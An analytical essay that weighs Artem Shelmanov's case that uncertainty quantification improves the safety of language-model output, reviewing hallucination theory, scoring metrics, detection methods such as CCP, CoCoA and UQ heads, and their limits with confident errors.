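# Artem Shelmanov's case that uncertainty quantification makes language model output safer

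## What Shelmanov argues, and the ideas the argument needs

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability, called a token probability, to each candidate for the next token. The resulting text can be fluent but false. A false or fabricated statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. One response is uncertainty quantification (UQ), which computes an uncertainty score alongside the output. The score is a number for the model's uncertainty about that output, and a higher score is meant to indicate that the output is more likely to be wrong.

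Artem Shelmanov is a senior research scientist at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He leads the development of LM-Polygraph, an open-source library that now has more than forty methods for computing and calibrating uncertainty scores, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2026). He and colleagues also teach a tutorial on uncertainty quantification. More than 300 people attended it at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference in Vienna in 2025, according to ACL's *AAAI 2026 Tutorial* notice, and they taught it again at the AAAI and ECIR conferences in 2026.

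### The four premises

Shelmanov's talk, interviews and tutorials together give an argument for UQ as a safety measure. It has four premises:

1. Language models will keep making errors.
2. Users cannot see which statements are the errors.
3. A model's internal signals partly reveal them.
4. Acting on those signals reduces harm.

He put the first premise most strongly in an August 2024 interview for MBZUAI's *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations*. Citing theoretical analyses, he said it is "mathematically impossible to prevent hallucinations in all cases" because of how developers design and train the models. His colleague Maxim Panov made the milder claim in the same article that even the best models will inevitably make errors.

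The main source for the second premise is the abstract of a talk Shelmanov gave in May 2024, MBZUAI's *Safety of Deploying NLP Models* (2024). He wrote that models fabricate facts "without providing users an apparent means to discern the veracity of their ...". The same phrase had already appeared in the abstract of *LM-Polygraph* (2023), the joint paper that introduced the library. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a small experiment in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and asked it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, but a user who saw only one of those answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

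A user who saw all three would have had a very good reason to suspect an error. The third premise is roughly that evidence of the error exists, but an ordinary chat window does not display it. That evidence may appear in repeated answers, in token probabilities, and in attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that govern how much each earlier token influences the next one. In a December 2025 interview for MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty*, Shelmanov said that he and his colleagues had worked on the problem for a couple of years and had noticed that attention weights and the raw values behind token probabilities gave a strong signal. They used that observation to build UQ heads, small trained networks that read a language model's internal signals and estimate whether a claim is false.

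The fourth premise concerns how uncertainty scores are used. Shelmanov told MBZUAI that a system could "highlight text fragments that are likely unreliable", so that users know what to cross-check. This needs claim-level detection, which scores each factual claim in a text separately. With only a single score for a whole biography, a reader would not know which date to look up. Other uses work on whole answers. In selective generation, a system shows an answer if its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. In deferral, it passes uncertain cases to a person. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), which has Shelmanov as last author, calls UQ a critical safety component for this reason and gives healthcare as a field where errors can have serious consequences. Shelmanov adds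 finance on his website.

In 2024, Shelmanov told MBZUAI that uncertainty quantification (UQ) still took too much computation for large-scale use, though he thought the work was getting close. By the end of 2025, he was describing UQ heads of 10 to 20 million parameters, much smaller than the models they monitor, as needing far less computation than the reward models that do a similar checking job.

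The argument covers less than the word "safety" might suggest. In the 2024 abstract, Shelmanov distinguishes UQ from two better-funded lines of work, the "alignment" of models through fine-tuning and the fact-checking of their output. He presents it as an approach to "another important problem", fabricated facts. A correct recipe for a poison is harmful but contains no fabrication, so there is no reason to expect an uncertainty score to flag it.

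Vashurin and colleagues argue that fact-checking is not enough because fact-checkers usually need an outside source such as a knowledge base, these sources are incomplete, and nobody can build an external checker for every possible task. UQ applies more widely because it draws on the model itself. But Preslav Nakov, another co-author, told MBZUAI that UQ can miss an inaccurate claim because the world changes while the method relies on what the model has already absorbed. He called that "a different kind of problem", but for a user who acts on an outdated drug dose it is the same problem, so it is also a challenge to the third premise.

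### Ranking errors and stating probabilities

An uncertainty score can be good in two different ways, and Shelmanov's argument relies much more on one than the other.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly and four incorrectly. An uncertainty quantification (UQ) method gives the correct answers scores from 0.01 to 0.06 and the wrong ones scores from 0.07 to 0.10. Error ranking is a method's ability to score wrong outputs higher than right ones, whatever the scale. Here it is perfect, so a system that hides every answer scoring above 0.065 will show all six correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

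The same scores, read as probabilities of error, add up to 0.55, so we should expect about half a mistake in ten answers, but there are four. Every answer has a stated confidence of at least 90%, yet only 60% of them are right, so the scores are poorly calibrated. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. If all ten answers instead had a score of 0.4, the scores would be calibrated, because the stated confidence of 60% would match the share of right answers, but they would no longer help anyone find the four errors.

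In the abstract of their Vienna tutorial, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues (2025) present hallucination detection and selective generation as uses of the uncertainty score, and introduce calibration separately, "for better interpretability". This division suits their aims, because hiding or flagging the worst outputs requires only that those outputs receive the highest uncertainty scores. Calibration can also be done afterwards. Vashurin and colleagues, who remark that raw scores can confuse the end user, take a set of outputs of known quality and fit a curve that turns each raw score into an expected quality. The curve never reverses the order of two outputs. A cruder version, which sorts scores into bins and reports the average quality of each bin, can change the order. But calibration becomes necessary when a person has to use the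 number to make a decision. A doctor who sees "0.10" beside a claim needs to know whether that means one chance in ten or, as in the toy example, a certain error.

Two measures of error ranking recur in the research. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) tracks how much quality rises as a system drops its most uncertain answers. Drop the most uncertain answer, then the next, and plot the average quality of what remains; the area under that curve is the AUC in the formula. PRR compares it with the area for random dropping and the area for an oracle that always drops the worst answer first:

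$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Random dropping gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score that is worse than chance comes out negative.

The other measure, PR-AUC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. A detector with a high PR-AUC finds the false claims without raising many false alarms. A detector that guesses at random scores about the share of false claims in the data, so a PR-AUC of 0.4 is no better than guessing if 40% of claims are false, but much better if only 5% are.

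The toy example shows how differently PR-AUC and PRR can react to the same error. If one of the four wrong answers gets the lowest uncertainty score of the ten, it becomes a confident error, a false output to which the model assigns low uncertainty. The PR-AUC falls from 1 to 0.85, because the detector still finds three of the four errors without a false alarm. The PRR, summed over the steps from dropping no answers to dropping nine, falls from 1 to about 0.15, because the confident error makes up a growing share of the remaining answers as the system becomes stricter. One error changes the scores far more in a set of ten than it would in a real test. Still, a defender of the argument should worry most about this kind of error, since tightening the threshold makes it worse.

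### Is hallucination inevitable?

Shelmanov may have had either of two bodies of theory in mind when he said "mathematically impossible", but he does not say which in the interview.

One argument comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a computable function from strings to strings and posit a ground-truth function *f* that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. On their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f* on some input. The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They list the models, at every stage of training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. They then define *f* so that, for every *i*, *f*(*sᵢ*) differs from the output of *hᵢ* on *sᵢ*. Every model in the list is therefore wrong on at least one input.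 If *f*(*sᵢ*) has to differ from the outputs of all the models up to *hᵢ* on *sᵢ*, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof works, but it gives Shelmanov less than he needs. The function *f* is constructed to defeat the listed models, and nothing ties it to the questions people ask about medicine or law. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still be wrong very rarely, as the title of another paper indicates: *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). The definition is also a problem, because *f* allows only one correct output per input, so a model that responds "I don't know" to a question with an answer counts as hallucinating. Xu and colleagues prove that no model can answer everything correctly, which most people would have granted, but it does not follow that a model must assert falsehoods.

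*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a corollary from the theorem that no method relying only on a model's internal mechanisms, as UQ does, can eliminate hallucination completely. Shelmanov can accept this, because his third premise claims only that internal signals partly reveal errors. But if he uses the theorem to motivate UQ, he must also acknowledge that it limits UQ.

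The other body of theory is statistical, and it better fits his phrase about how models are "designed and trained". It begins with Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in its training data. Kalai and Vempala showed that, after the first stage of training, a calibrated model should hallucinate on such facts at a rate at least about equal to the share that appear exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their definition of a fact is peculiar, however. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a statement counts as a fact in this framework if the source of the training documents could have produced it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true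 statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues generalised the result in 2025 by comparing two tasks: producing valid statements, and sorting given statements into valid and invalid. Producing them is at least as hard. Use the model as a sorter by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Then, in the simplest case,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

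In this formula, err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the sorter's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid statements, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training data contain no information about the date, the sorter does little better than chance, err_sort is near one half, and the bound on false output approaches 100%. The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration, namely how much the share of statements above the cut-off differs between the model's output and the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

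A model can avoid errors if the last term, δ, is allowed to grow, which means the model stops imitating its training text and outputs "I don't know" where the text would have given a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been through pretraining. They prove that avoiding hallucination is possible by describing a system that uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would be nearly useless, but it would never hallucinate, so it refutes the strong reading of Shelmanov's sentence. It doesn't refute the weaker reading that no broadly useful model has yet avoided hallucination, which is a claim about engineering and incentives.

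Kalai and colleagues argue persuasively that test scoring gives models an incentive to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. They propose that a test should state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains on average from answering only if *p* is above *t*. The deduction is one point at a target of 50% and nine points at 90%.

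Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a test that does penalise mistakes, *AA-Omniscience*. They gave models 6,000 hard factual questions and no search tools, and told them to answer only if confident. Their "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. In late 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 81%.

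A year later, the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm behind the test, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly on the updated version. This was fourteen months after Kalai and colleagues, three of the four of them at OpenAI, had explained why models guess. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If guessing were mathematically necessary, the rates would not vary this much among models on sale at the same time.

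Abstaining means giving up some correct answers. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%. The published figures imply about 65% for Opus 5.5, if the updated test keeps the 2025 formulas. On an earlier version of the test, where Argon's rate was 15%, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon 13 points behind GPT-6 Astra in accuracy but almost level overall, 42 against 43. The overall score deducts one point per mistake, which corresponds to the 50% target. A hospital might prefer the 90% target, which deducts nine points per mistake. The October figures would then give Argon about 29, Carbon about 16 and Opus 5.5 about minus 91, assuming that the models answered just as before.

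So the first premise holds for current models. Even Argon gave wrong answers to about 2% of all the questions, and most of its rivals did much worse. A model that gets 48% of hard questions right and only 2% wrong must be separating what it can answer from what it cannot, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect that separation in the model's internals. But the remaining errors may be harder for UQ to catch. The hallucination rate counts all wrong answers equally, however confident the model was, and a model that already abstains when it is uncertain could be left with mostly confident errors.

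## Whether a model's internal signals reveal its errors

The most obvious internal signal is the probability a model assigned to the words it wrote. This probability alone is a crude guide to truth, because a word can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to the facts. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models*, the slides for a workshop talk, Panov (2025) gives the example of a model that could recommend seeing a "doctor" or a "physician" and assigns 50% to each word. A score based only on these probabilities would indicate 50% confidence in the advice, although both words give the same advice.

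### Filtering the probabilities

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a model choosing its next word can be uncertain about which fact to mention, how to word it, or the fact itself. Only the last kind of uncertainty bears on whether the claim is true, and they designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to isolate it.

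The method first splits a text into single claims and finds the words that express each one. For each of those words, it takes the model's ten most probable candidates for that position and substitutes them one at a time. A second, much smaller model then compares each new version with the original and labels it as entailing the original, contradicting it, or neither. A candidate that entails the original is a synonym, and one that contradicts it is a rival answer to the same question. Any other candidate would have started a different claim, so the method ignores it. The score for a word is

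$$\mathrm{CCP}(\text{word}) = \frac{\sum P(\text{candidates that entail})}{\sum P(\text{candidates that entail or contradict})}$$

where the word itself counts among the candidates that entail.

In one example, the open model Vicuna 13B wrote "He died in a plane crash in 1928" and gave 1928 a probability of 36.5%. The alternative years were 1930 (21.1%), 1929 (4.0%), 1933 (2.6%), 1931 (1.0%) and 1956 (0.4%). "Norway" had 8.0%, but the score excludes it because it would give the place of his death instead of the year. The score for 1928 is its probability divided by the total for all six years, 36.5/65.6, or about 0.56.

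That number measures confidence, so higher is better. To get an uncertainty score for the whole claim, the method multiplies the scores of its words and subtracts the product from one. Function words such as "in" count as 1. The raw probabilities of "died", "plane", "crash" and "1928" multiply to about 0.17, which would give an uncertainty of 0.83. If the main alternatives to "died", "plane" and "crash" are synonyms or changes of subject, those words can have CCP scores close to 1, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.45. In that case, much of the original uncertainty was unrelated to how or when the man died.

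Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. For the English texts, they labeled claims as true or false using FactScore, an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5. CCP scored 0.66 on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, 0.71 on Jais 13B and 0.58 on GPT-3.5-turbo. The best competing method scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower on each model.

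The filter evidently removes some noise, but the resulting detector is weak. Its PR-AUC on Vicuna's biographies was 0.24, and guessing would have done nearly as well because about 22% of the claims were false. The detector can also score a true claim as more uncertain than a false one. "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the human annotators marked as false, got an uncertainty of 0.141, while "Tiger Woods is a professional golfer" got 0.276, so any threshold low enough to flag the first claim would also flag the second.

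In the paper's most striking result, CCP, which uses no outside knowledge, did better than FactScore, which could consult Wikipedia. Measured against human labels, CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 and FactScore had 0.72. But the comparison used only 100 claims, about 30 of them false, and FactScore gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which put it at a disadvantage because ROC-AUC measures ranking.

The results for OpenAI's models are less encouraging. CCP scored only 0.58 on GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.56 on GPT-4's biographies in Arabic. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's interface hurt the method by revealing only five candidates per word, but cutting ten candidates to five lowered the score by just 0.02 in their own test. They also note that GPT-4 made few false claims. With about 15 errors in 200 claims, the estimate is noisy, but a low error rate does not by itself pull ROC-AUC towards 0.5. Better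 models may also make fewer of the errors that show up in their probabilities, but two models from 2023 are too few to tell.

### Comparing an answer with other answers

CCP examines a single text. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai suggest another source of evidence, which is what the model writes when it gets the same question again. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying them:

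$$U(y) = -\log p(y) \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

Here *y* is the answer the user would see, *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gives it, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are other answers sampled from the model. The function *s* measures how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The first factor is large when *y* is improbable, and the second is large when *y* differs in meaning from the other answers.

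Panov's slides include a similarity table for five sampled sentences about the capital of France, three naming Paris and two naming Lyon. From that table, "The capital of France is Paris" has an average disagreement of 0.33 and "The capital of France is Lyon" has 0.45. If the model gives each sentence a probability of 0.2, token probabilities cannot separate them, but their CoCoA scores are about 0.52 and 0.72, so the wrong sentence ranks as more uncertain.

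Because the formula multiplies its two factors, a low value for either one can make the whole uncertainty score low. An answer that the model repeats every time scores close to zero even if its wording is improbable. This is appropriate when the answer is correct and can be phrased in many ways, but if the model has learned something false, the low score wrongly suggests that the answer is reliable. Adding the factors would avoid this problem, but Vashurin and colleagues tried it in an early version of the paper and it ranked errors less well.

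They justify the formula with minimum Bayes risk, a rule that picks the output with the smallest expected loss when compared with the other outputs the model might have written. If any difference in wording counts as a loss of one, the expected loss is one minus the answer's probability. If the loss is the difference in meaning, the expected loss is the average disagreement. CoCoA uses a loss that multiplies the difference in meaning by the answer's own uncertainty. This relates the methods neatly, but it doesn't show that multiplying is right, because the chosen loss already contains the product. "Risk" here also means disagreement with the model's other answers, which may all be false.

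So the case for CoCoA has to rest on experiments. Panov reports the following prediction-rejection ratios (PRR) for whole answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B:

| Method | Llama: questions | Llama: summaries | Llama: translation | Gemma: questions | Gemma: summaries | Gemma: translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.353 | 0.173 | 0.395 | 0.382 | 0.317 | 0.479 | 0.350 |
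| Perplexity | 0.392 | 0.354 | 0.402 | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.548 | 0.414 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.339 | 0.119 | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.048 | 0.353 | 0.274 |
| CCP | 0.322 | 0.195 | 0.343 | 0.392 | 0.338 | 0.428 | 0.336 |
| RAUQ | 0.354 | 0.335 | 0.494 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.613 | 0.428 |
| CoCoA | 0.413 | 0.283 | 0.506 | 0.464 | 0.385 | 0.626 | 0.446 |

Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which makes long answers look uncertain. Perplexity corrects for that by averaging over tokens. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across those groups. RAUQ uses attention weights.

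CoCoA has the best score in five of the six columns. In the sixth, summaries by Llama, perplexity has the best score by a wide margin. But CoCoA's mean of 0.446 is less than half of what a perfect ranking would gain over random dropping, and perplexity gets 0.414 without generating any extra answers. For many applications the difference may not justify the extra computation. Vashurin and colleagues also describe CoCoA Light, which needs less computation because a small model learns to predict the average disagreement from the language model's internal representation of one answer. It needs no labels for right and wrong, and they report a negligible loss of performance.

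Semantic entropy does surprisingly badly for such a well-known method, probably in part because it scores the question using all the sampled answers, when the task is to judge one particular answer. CCP did well on claims in biographies, but on whole answers it loses its advantage and falls slightly below sequence probability. The CoCoA paper cites the earlier LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues for a similar point, that methods combining probability with agreement sometimes do worse than hoped in practice.

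In the early version of the CoCoA paper, the PRR calculation stops once a system has dropped half of its answers, to keep extreme rejection from inflating the results. This also leaves out the strictest thresholds, which matters for safety because confident errors do the most damage there.

### Reading the attention weights

Token probabilities have another weakness that more sampling does not directly fix. The model computes each one based on the text so far, even if that text is wrong. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Unconditional Truthfulness*. They asked Gemma 7B which language has the most speakers worldwide, excluding official languages of the United States. The model wrongly began its answer with "Spanish", which it gave a low probability, but it gave high probabilities to all the words that followed. Averaging the probabilities over the sentence therefore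 makes the wrong answer look confident.

Their remedy uses attention weights so that low confidence in an early token also lowers confidence in the tokens that follow. In 76% of cases, Gemma's strongest attention went to the token just before the one it was generating. They therefore trained a small regression model to estimate, from the attention between neighbouring tokens, how far to trust a token if the one before it was wrong.

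RAUQ, a later method, uses the same idea without training on labelled errors. Panov illustrates it with an output from Llama 3.1 8B that described King Henry as holding a falcon in a portrait where he holds gloves and a dagger. A language model has many attention heads, each of which produces its own set of attention weights. One of Llama's heads had high attention at the correct tokens and low attention at the invented falcon. RAUQ selects the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token, and lowers the confidence score where that attention drops.

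I find this the cleanest support for Shelmanov's third premise, since the method needed no examples of hallucinations. But the support is modest, because RAUQ's mean PRR is only 0.014 higher than perplexity's.

UQ heads get much larger gains by learning from labelled examples. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that takes two inputs for each token: the attention weights from every attention head to a few preceding tokens, and the log-probabilities of the top candidates for that position. The UQ head marks which tokens belong to the claim and passes the whole sequence through one or two transformer layers. It then averages the results over the claim's tokens and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The language model stays frozen, so its text does not change.

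In the first version of the paper, Shelmanov and colleagues estimated that a head has around 10 million parameters and takes up 40 megabytes of memory. Running it added about 5% to the time Mistral 7B took to generate text, compared with 8.6% for CCP. Neither figure includes the time needed to split the text into claims.

The researchers had Mistral write 3,300 biographies. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then split them into claims and labeled each as supported, unsupported or too general to check. This cost about 100 dollars for each language model. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 97% of 97 English claims and 83% of 98 German ones.

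This changes what the third premise means. CCP and CoCoA compute a score from the model's behaviour by a fixed rule, whereas a UQ head learns which patterns inside one model tend to accompany statements that another model labels false. The head still needs no outside source when it runs, but its training drew on outside knowledge. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so a head may score well partly because it has learned GPT-4o's mistakes. This is unlikely to explain much of the head's lead, given how accurate the English labels are.

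### How far a trained detector carries over

After training on English biographies, the UQ head for Mistral 7B reached a PR-AUC of 0.660 on new biographies, against 0.496 for CCP. Shelmanov and colleagues then tested the head on other topics. The table also includes two earlier trained detectors. SAPLMA uses hidden states, the internal vectors a model computes for each token, and Lookback Lens uses the share of attention that goes to the prompt.

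| Method | Biographies | Cities | Movies | Inventions | Books | Artworks | Landmarks | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.099 | 0.163 | 0.110 | 0.264 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| CCP | 0.496 | 0.368 | 0.267 | 0.380 | 0.167 | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.171 |
| SAPLMA | 0.536 | 0.435 | 0.269 | 0.350 | 0.292 | 0.534 | 0.350 | 0.235 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.557 | 0.449 | 0.254 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.464 | 0.257 | 0.295 |
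| UQ head | 0.660 | 0.487 | 0.466 | 0.485 | 0.395 | 0.561 | 0.340 | 0.369 |

The head beats CCP on every topic, often by a wide margin, and its only loss is to SAPLMA, on landmarks. This is good evidence that something inside the model distinguishes false claims from true ones, and not only in biographies. But detection is still far from reliable. The PR-AUC on events is 0.369, so averaged over all levels of recall, most of the flagged claims are true.

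Shelmanov attributes the transfer to using attention rather than hidden states. He told MBZUAI that a detector trained on hidden states "tends to memorize which topics it handles well and which it doesn't". The training runs are consistent with this, since heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while attention-based heads could train for more than ten. On biographies held back from training, a head using only hidden states scored 0.582, and one using attention and probabilities scored 0.642.

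But the table shows that attention alone is not enough. Lookback Lens also uses attention, and SAPLMA beats it on four of the seven new topics. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to Lookback Lens's simple linear design, which is plausible, because the UQ head scored only 0.556 when a linear model replaced its transformer. The head's advantage seems to come from the combination of its inputs and architecture.

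The claims about other languages need more care. MBZUAI's article reported that UQ heads beat other systems by 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. These figures are percentage points of PR-AUC over the best untrained method, and they match the rounded figures in the first version of the paper. In the final version, the gains over untrained methods are about 15, 11 and 9 points. The gains over the best trained rival are smaller, at 6 points in German, 8 in Chinese and half a point in Russian, where the rival is Lookback Lens. It is still remarkable that a detector trained only on English works at all in Chinese. All of these texts were biographies, though, so the detector was doing the same task in a different language.

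The results get worse when the task changes. The biography-trained head scored 0.359 on science questions, against 0.314 for the best untrained method, and 0.420 against 0.408 on questions that invite common misconceptions. On medical questions it scored 0.555, slightly below the 0.561 of plain claim probability, which matters for anyone who wants to use UQ in healthcare.

Panov reports a harder test of six other trained detectors. All six were trained on question answering, and he applied them to two summarization datasets and one translation dataset. The best, a hidden-state detector called MIND, had a mean PRR of 0.099, while sequence probability, which needs no training, had 0.342. On translation, SAPLMA scored −0.250, worse than dropping outputs at random. The two detectors that rely on attention, Lookback Lens and the regression model of Vazhentsev and colleagues, averaged −0.013 and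 0.091.

UQ heads were not among the six and might have done better, though I would not expect it, since the others did poorly even with attention. Shelmanov and colleagues list transfer to translation and summarization as an open question.

A UQ head also performs worse when it is trained on text from a different language model. When the researchers trained a head for Gemma 2 on text that Mistral had written, its PR-AUC on biographies fell from 0.461 to 0.435. That is still far above CCP's 0.307, but they recommend generating new training data for each model. A hospital that wanted a UQ head for discharge summaries should therefore expect to collect and label errors in discharge summaries first, and to do it again when it changes models. It would also need access to the model's attention weights, which companies selling closed models do not normally provide. The published heads are for open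 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on the much larger models that most people use.

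## Confident errors that uncertainty scores miss

All of these methods look for signs that a model is unsure, so they can miss a falsehood that the model produces without any such sign. This is the main objection to Shelmanov's argument. Panov told MBZUAI in 2024 that "our approach is capable of identifying" the errors that models make, which is true of some errors. In the slides for Panov's talk, a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada, and the answer gets an illustrative uncertainty score of 0.58 on one slide and 0.90 on another. Both scores exceed the slides' threshold of 0.3, so a system would withhold the answer.

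Suppose instead that the model gives "Toronto" a probability of 0.95 and repeats it in every sample. The negative log-probability is about 0.05 and the disagreement between samples is 0, so CoCoA, which multiplies the two, gives an uncertainty of 0. Suppose the same model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, with a probability of 0.80, but says "Sydney" in one of five samples. If the similarity measure treats the two cities as completely different answers, the score is 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.04. The right answer therefore ranks as more uncertain than the wrong one. Since no score can be lower than 0, any threshold that hides "Toronto" hides every other answer.

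### Where confident errors come from

A model that has learned its training data well may confidently repeat a falsehood that appears in it often enough. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did not design their method to catch such errors. It targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Resampling exposes that kind of error but not a misconception that the model repeats every time, and Farquhar and colleagues write that their method "does not guarantee factuality".

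A fact can also change after training, which is the limit Nakov conceded. This case is harder for Shelmanov's argument than the Toronto case because the model correctly learned a true statement that only later became false. A detector might learn that questions about drug doses are risky in general, but no internal signal can show that a particular dose changed last month.

Other confident errors start with a word the model was unsure of, such as the "Spanish" in Gemma's answer about the most spoken language. Vazhentsev and colleagues derive their correction from the law of total probability. The corrected confidence *c* in token number *i* is

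$$c_i = m_i\,c_{i-1} + g_i\,(1 - c_{i-1})$$

Here *mᵢ* is the language model's probability for the token, assuming the previous token is right, and *gᵢ* is the regression model's estimate if the previous token is wrong. Suppose the first word has a probability of 0.3, the next has 0.95, and the regression model's estimate is 0.1. The corrected confidence in the second word is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.36, which is lower than 0.95 because the first word is probably wrong.

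Vazhentsev and colleagues report that this correction beat earlier methods across nine datasets and three models, but Panov's tests showed that the advantage did not hold on new tasks. The correction also depends on there being some uncertainty about the earlier word to carry over. If the first word is "Toronto" with a probability of 0.95, the same calculation gives the second word a confidence of 0.91.

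### How often models are confidently wrong

A model can be confidently wrong even about a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and consistently over six attempts. They then put each question into a longer prompt, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project. When the model gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers scored above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

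That range alone proves little, since any imperfect threshold leaves some errors on the wrong side. Stronger evidence is that the same questions tended to produce confident errors under different prompts. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under the child's prompt with those under a second prompt, about two students preparing for a test. For Mistral 7B on one dataset, the two sets overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. So these errors are partly systematic. The experiment excludes questions on which the model has learned a false answer, so it shows that confident errors also have another source, but it doesn't measure how common errors like the Toronto one are.

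The results also suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, increases overconfidence. Before this training, about 20% of Mistral's errors under the child's prompt had a probability of at least 0.5. In the tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. This is bad for calibration, but it need not harm error ranking, because the probabilities of right answers may have risen too.

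The same caution applies to a finding in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 21 UQ methods. Among the open models tested, every method gave larger models lower uncertainty scores. Larger models also tend to make fewer errors, so the lower scores may be justified. Even so, a developer who replaces a model with a larger or more heavily tuned one should not keep the old threshold.

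A model's wording is also an unreliable guide to its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, such as "I think", they calculated how consistent a model's repeated answers were on average when it used that phrase, then used that average to predict the consistency of other answers with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same phrase may therefore signal different levels of confidence in trivia and in science. This is a good reason to compute a score instead of trusting the wording. But the study also measured confidence by consistency, so it would count confident wording as justified even for a false answer, if the model repeated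 that answer every time.

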